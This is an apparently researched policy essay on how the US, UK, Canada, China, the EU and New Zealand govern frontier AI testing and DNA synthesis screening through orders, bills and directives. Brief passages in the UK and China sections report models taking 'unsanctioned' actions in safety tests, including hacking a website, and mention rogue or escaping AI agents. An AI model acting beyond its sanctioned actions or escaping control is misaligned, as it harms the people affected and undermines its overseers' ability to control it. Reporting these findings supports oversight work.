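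The main disagreement is over whether the federal standard should be a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. The White House issued a legislative framework in March 2026, and in June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill with a temporary ceiling. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, and required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Mondaq reported that by August, opposition to preemption had stalled the bipartisan effort.

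Democrats have since moved towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

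CAISI's position is precarious because the Commerce Department set it up and the secretary could rename it on his own authority. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill, S. 3952, that would have CAISI's parent agency, NIST, establish standards and evaluation tools for AI and guard against the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. That would give the work a firmer basis in law. But standards and tools don't oblige a developer to hand over a model, and a duty on NIST wouldn't necessarily protect CAISI as an office.

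Lawmakers often try to add such proposals to the annual defence authorisation bill because Congress passes one nearly every year. In November 2026, though, the AI provisions they were pushing to add concerned chip exports. Lawmakers circulated text from four bills on the subject, including one that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions.

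Compulsory testing has support outside Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier developers should have to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would go further and let the government halt deployment of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Either proposal would give the government a new power, because under Order 14409 it can only ask for early access.

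### The DNA screening bills

DNA screening has broader support. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised an open letter of 3 June 2026 that asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA and makers of synthesis machines. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies and American DNA manufacturers, as well as life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials.

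The letter, which *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* printed in full, calls the evidence on present-day risks from AI "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. It asks for records of every DNA order so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial check. It suggests that, until Congress acts, states should consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. The DNA manufacturers' support is harder to discount than the AI companies', because the manufacturers would have to do the screening.

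Two bills would extend screening to suppliers that the November 2026 policy does not cover. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026. The table uses the text in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Federally funded life-science researchers and the suppliers that sell to them | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells synthesis machines, to people in the United States |
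| Who writes the rules | NIST writes the technical standards | The Commerce Department, in coordination with NIST, within a year |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Penalties | Loss of federal funding and possible fraud liability | Court orders, and damages of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies |
| Funding | Depends on what is available | Authorises none |
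| Status | Takes full effect in October 2027 | With the Senate Commerce Committee |

The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That wording suggests that the bill relies on Congress's power to regulate trade, which covers private buyers and sellers whether or not they take federal money. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them.

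S. 3741 would create a system for suppliers to submit suspicious orders confidentially, which could help detect a customer splitting a dangerous sequence among several companies. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. But the bill doesn't expressly require suppliers to keep records of orders, which was one of the open letter's two main requests. It applies to companies that "synthesize and sell" DNA, so a reseller that makes none itself might not be covered, and it doesn't cover American suppliers' sales abroad. NTI's proposed merger would cover both resellers and sales abroad.

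The bill would replace only those earlier federal guidelines that are voluntary. The purchasing rules in the November policy bind grantees, so they would apparently continue alongside the new regulations, and suppliers could face two lists of dangerous sequences. Since NIST is part of the Commerce Department, officials could combine the lists, but it would be safer for Congress to tell them to.

Another, less demanding bill has advanced further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026) would support NIST's work on screening, authorise $5 million a year for it from 2027 to 2031, and set up a consortium to agree on best practices. It passed the House and reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. The bill would help with the funding shortage that threatens the November policy, but it wouldn't require any supplier to screen orders.

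### Should Congress put the directives into law?

The strongest reason for Congress to legislate is that a statute could bind the suppliers and developers that funding conditions and voluntary agreements don't cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several American companies shipped fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A screening law could make those companies liable.

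Another good reason to legislate is that a statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warns that "policy whiplash" between administrations would weaken the incentive to invest in screening. However, S. 3741 says only that the attorney general "may" sue a violator, so an administration that disliked the law could choose not to bring cases. Agencies can also miss statutory deadlines by years, as happened with the AI in Government Act.

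Congress can fund the work it requires, but it doesn't always do so. S. 3741 would give Commerce a large new job without authorising any spending on it. H.R. 3029 would authorise $25 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

Critics of statutes usually object that Congress revises them too slowly for a fast-moving technology. S. 3741 would partly address this by leaving the details to regulations and letting officials provisionally add dangerous sequences to the list used for screening. But the duty to screen would still be based on that list, and an AI-designed sequence may resemble nothing on it. The bill would have NIST research tools that predict what a sequence does. If those tools come to work better than a list, Commerce might need Congress to change the screening duty itself.

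Small firms would bear a larger burden relative to their sales. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replies that several screening programs are free. That helps, but paying someone to question customers and prepare for audits probably costs more than the software. The bill offers suppliers technical help and allows faster review for established institutions such as universities. A new biotechnology company with no track record might still wait longer for its DNA.

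The last objection is that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors. The endorsements of S. 3741 listed by Senator Tom Cotton's office give this some support. They include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, large suppliers that already screen, and Aclid, which sells screening services. A mandate would raise their rivals' costs more than their own. But a supplier that already pays for screening while others skip it would also have a legitimate reason to support the bill. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, treats the industry's support as a sign that economic and security interests align. The details of the rules will show which motive prevails. Open standards and free test sets would let small suppliers qualify, while a requirement to use one company's software would be a warning sign.

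Some members of Congress want to defund an order rather than codify one. Six days after Trump signed Order 14365, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to bar agencies from spending federal funds to carry it out (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). He also offered it as an amendment to a spending package, which is more promising because a president is less willing to veto the government's budget than a standalone bill.

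### The November 2026 elections and the end of the 119th Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where Hakeem Jeffries is due to become speaker in January. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, so Order 14365 will probably face more new state laws in 2027.

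The immediate change in Congress is who can investigate. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's consent. Democrats have promised to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and they could also ask the Commerce Department what happened to its list of state laws.

Passing laws will be harder because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They are also well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto. Bills with sponsors from both parties, such as those on DNA screening, therefore have a better chance than a frontier AI law that Trump could portray as an attack on American companies. A law that only preempted state laws looks much less likely than it did in June. Democrats also haven't settled how to organise their own work. Some incoming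 committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI that might take over some of their jurisdiction.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that it hasn't enacted lapses. That would include S. 3741, H.R. 10197, S. 3952 and the FRONTIER Act. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee, and the House would have to pass H.R. 3029 again. The signatories of the June letter wanted Congress to act before the January deadline. NTI is now aiming for a merged screening law early in the next Congress. Trump's orders don't lapse when the Congress ends, so the November screening policy and the campaign against state AI laws will continue in the meantime.

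## How do other governments direct this work?

Trump relies on orders partly because he can't count on Congress to pass his bills. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons has less need of decrees, because members of the governing party seldom vote down their own leader's bills. Prime ministers also have little power to issue decrees. English judges ruled in the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the king could not change the law by proclamation, which is close to what the US Supreme Court told Truman. But British ministers can reorganise the government without a new Act, and they have made much of the country's AI policy that way.

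### United Kingdom: an institute without a statute

Rishi Sunak, the UK's Conservative prime minister, set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. He did not need an Act of Parliament because the institute was a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which could hire staff and pay them from its own budget. Without an Act, the institute had no legal powers over companies, so it tested the models that developers agreed to hand over.

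Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused its work on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and free speech. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later, and both institutes continued testing.

A bigger upheaval came in July 2026 without a change of party, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and abolished DSIT on his first day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, and a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when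 governments reorganise them at random.

AISI has nonetheless fared better than its American counterpart. In August 2026 it published findings that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions in safety tests, including hacking a website. That same month, members of Congress began asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Neither body has its own statute, so the difference must come mostly from how much successive governments wanted the work done.

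### What AISI can't demand

AISI's weakness is its dependence on companies and the American government. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but Narayan admitted that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

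A committee of MPs wants to replace this goodwill with law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it also wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable.

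A British law would help less than the committee may hope. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, and most developers would probably accept that to keep their British customers. But a developer that offers a model only to American organisations has no British sales to lose, so such a law would have been of little use in the case of Mythos 5.1.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill to impose them. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

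On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was drawing on a letter in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His response was mostly to create committees and seek agreements. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It asks companies to be open and offers them AISI's help with testing. The one bill it promises to pass, on cyber security, would require operators of essential services, the likely victims of a rogue AI agent, to report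 serious attacks within 24 hours, but would place no duty on the agent's developer.

### British DNA screening is still voluntary

In October 2024, three months after taking office, the UK's Labour government published guidance on screening synthetic DNA. The previous Conservative government had committed in a 2023 strategy to act on the misuse of engineering biology. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is for every user and provider operating in the country, so it covers the privately funded buyers that the US policy misses. But a supplier that ignores it faces no penalty.

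Ministers have been considering whether to go further. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report from August 2026 based on unnamed sources, said one option was to amend existing laws so that suppliers must check their customers and tell the authorities about worrying orders. Officials were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large collections of genome data. No bill had followed by early December. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the government commissioned a survey with DSIT and RAND Europe on how screening works in practice, and invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, to present a study of the costs and benefits.

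The government has been quicker to fund this work than to legislate. In October it announced an independent non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of government funding. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million between them in computing, model credits, access and technical support. The lab will start with early detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments, neither of which would stop anyone from ordering dangerous DNA. The lab will also depend on two companies whose products are part of the risk. That would be a serious conflict of interest for a regulator, but it matters less for a body that only does research.

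### Canada: a directive that grades each system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees spending and the management of the public service. It is the nearest foreign equivalent to OMB's memoranda on government AI, and it predates the two discussed earlier. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

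The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, and the safeguards increase with the level. The department must also update the assessment whenever the system's function or scope changes, and notify people before a decision.

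| Level | Expected effect of the decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high; permanent | A person |

A level IV system also needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, according to the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated draft guide.

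The scoring can affect which rules apply to a system near the boundary between two levels. In the version used before 2025, level II ran from 26 to 50 per cent of the maximum risk score and level III from 51 to 75 per cent. A department that earned at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risks could deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system with a risk score of 56 per cent would start at level III, but the deduction would lower its score to about 48 per cent (0.85 × 56) and move it to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. This rewards departments for taking precautions, but each department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, so it has a reason to answer in its own favour.

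The Canadian method still has an advantage over the American memoranda. An American agency avoids all the safeguards if it successfully argues that its system isn't high-impact, while a Canadian department that does the same usually moves down only one impact level.

Under the directive, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. These range from extra reporting and training to limits on a department's spending, and individual officials can face discipline, up to dismissal. The Treasury Board decides whether to impose these penalties, and citizens can't demand them. A person harmed by an automated decision can still ask a court to review it under ordinary administrative law.

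The Treasury Board reviews the directive periodically and has amended it several times. The third review, which led to amendments in 2023, included a proposal to replace references to "Canadians" with wider terms such as "clients", according to a consultation document from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Many people subject to the government's decisions, such as visa applicants, aren't Canadian. The fourth review led to changes on 24 June 2025 that strengthened testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The questionnaire has also grown, from 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in an earlier version to 65 and 41 in the Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

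The directive has had a much smoother history than the American rules, but the Liberals have governed throughout, including after Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025. Nobody knows whether a Conservative government would keep it. It has already outlasted the more ambitious proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated private companies but died with Parliament's other unfinished bills in January 2025.

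### China: party direction comes first

The Chinese Communist Party controls the bodies that write both directives and statutes, so China's government doesn't have to choose between a weak directive and a slow statute. Party leaders set the direction, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, and ministries issue more detailed measures. In some areas, party and state offices are the same organisation. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online AI services, is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

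The Cyberspace Administration of China's best-known AI rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can order a company that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service, and can use the penalties in existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. No current US presidential directive imposes such binding duties on private developers. However, the measures don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. They therefore mostly address what users might see, and would do little about an agent that escaped during a company's internal tests.

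China's Biosecurity Law is an example of party direction becoming law. In February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Xi called for making biosecurity part of the national security system and speeding up work on a biosecurity law. The legislature adopted the law that October, and it took effect in April 2021. It sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier kinds. It also bars individuals from buying or possessing equipment and biological agents on a control list, and requires institutions to keep their purchases of listed items traceable. American policy has no restriction this broad on private buyers, though the reach of China's restriction depends on what officials put on the list.

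ChinaTalk argues that screening DNA orders belongs on the agenda of US–China talks on AI. One reason is that Chinese developers release many of their models openly, which weakens any safeguards on them. The article also argues that screening is fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers almost nothing, so neither government would have to give up much to cooperate. The claim about cost seems right, but verification would be harder than the article implies, since inspectors would need to test suppliers inside the other country.

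One-party rule in China removes the risk that a successor will revoke everything on the first day, but policy can still change. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. In December 2022, the leaders who had defended strict COVID-19 controls for almost three years abandoned most of them within weeks. A Chinese company can be fairly sure who will be in power in five years, but it may get less warning of a reversal than an American company, which can read the opposition's platform. Chinese courts also cannot strike down State Council regulations, so a company that thinks one is unlawful has to lobby officials privately.

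### Legislation in the European Union and New Zealand

The European Union (EU) already regulates advanced AI by statute. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and fine their developers. British MPs want the UK to have similar access to models.

The EU would regulate DNA screening through a different law, the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. One reason for the proposal, according to its text in a Council of the EU document, is that national rules on screening products such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens differ or don't exist. The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.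 The position they adopted that day was on a companion directive about modified microbes and organ processing, so headlines about an agreed "biotech law" overstated the progress on screening. At that point the ministers and the European Parliament still had to settle their positions on the regulation and then agree on a text.

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and purchasing, and a compulsory rule for everyone. Britain has the first, the United States has chosen a version of the second, and the European Commission has proposed the third.

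New Zealand could have been the first country to require screening by law. Its Gene Technology Bill, introduced in December 2024, would let the government regulate DNA screening and benchtop synthesisers. But the bill has been held up by its main purpose, which is to relax the rules on genetic modification. The journalist McGregor reported that New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, refused to support the bill in October 2025 because it would allow the release of modified organisms into the environment. The parties were still negotiating the following May, according to *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (Steele, 2026). In August 2026 the bill was still at its second reading (New Zealand Parliament, *Gene Technology Bill*, 2026). If it hasn't passed by the general election due on 7 November, it will lapse unless the new Parliament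 revives it.

In both places, screening is a small part of a large bill about something else. This can help screening pass, because few people oppose it, but an argument over genetically modified crops can also delay a measure against bioweapons for years. The American screening bills don't have this problem because they stand alone, but Congress has to make time for them separately.

### Constitution or political choice?

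| | Main instrument | Who enforces it | Does it bind private AI developers? | DNA screening | What happened when leaders changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Presidential orders and funding conditions | The White House and funding agencies | Not at present | Required for federally funded buyers from October 2027 | Trump revoked Biden's AI order; agencies rewrote much of the work |
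| United Kingdom | Ministers' decisions and guidance | Ministers, but only inside government | No | Voluntary for everyone; ministers are considering a law | AISI survived with a new name and a new department |
| Canada | Treasury Board directive | The Treasury Board | No | Outside the directive | No change of party since 2019 |
| China | Party direction, laws and ministry measures | Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration | Yes, if they serve the public | Separate controls on listed equipment and agents | No change of party |
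| European Union | Regulations | The Commission and national authorities | Yes | Proposed for everyone | A regulation stays until the EU amends it |
| New Zealand | A bill | A regulator, if the bill passes | No | Proposed regulations for suppliers and machines | The bill stalled inside the coalition |

Some of the American pattern follows from the Constitution. Voters elect the president and Congress separately, so a president may face a hostile legislature for years, which is a strong reason to act alone. The Constitution is also why a president can easily revoke a predecessor's orders but cannot overrule a state's law by order.

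Other features are choices, though people often blame them on the constitution. The need for 60 votes in the Senate comes from the Senate's own rules, which a majority could change. Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen, but has so far decided not to. Trump also chose to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day. He could have amended it, or left it in force while his officials wrote a replacement, as he did with the national security memorandum.

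Voluntary testing of AI models is the clearest example of a deliberate choice, because Britain has also chosen it. Labour has had a large majority since 2024 and could have passed a testing law without opposition votes, so gridlock can't fully explain the American approach. Both governments want developers to invest and share information, and worry about driving them away. Britain has an extra reason for caution because the leading developers are mostly foreign.

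As New Zealand shows, a prime minister in a parliamentary system has this freedom only when one party, or a united coalition, controls the chamber. A law that passes easily can also be repealed easily. If Burnham passed an AI Act in 2027, a new government with its own majority could repeal it soon after the next election. An American law on the same subject would be much harder to pass, but a president who opposed it could not repeal it without both houses of Congress.
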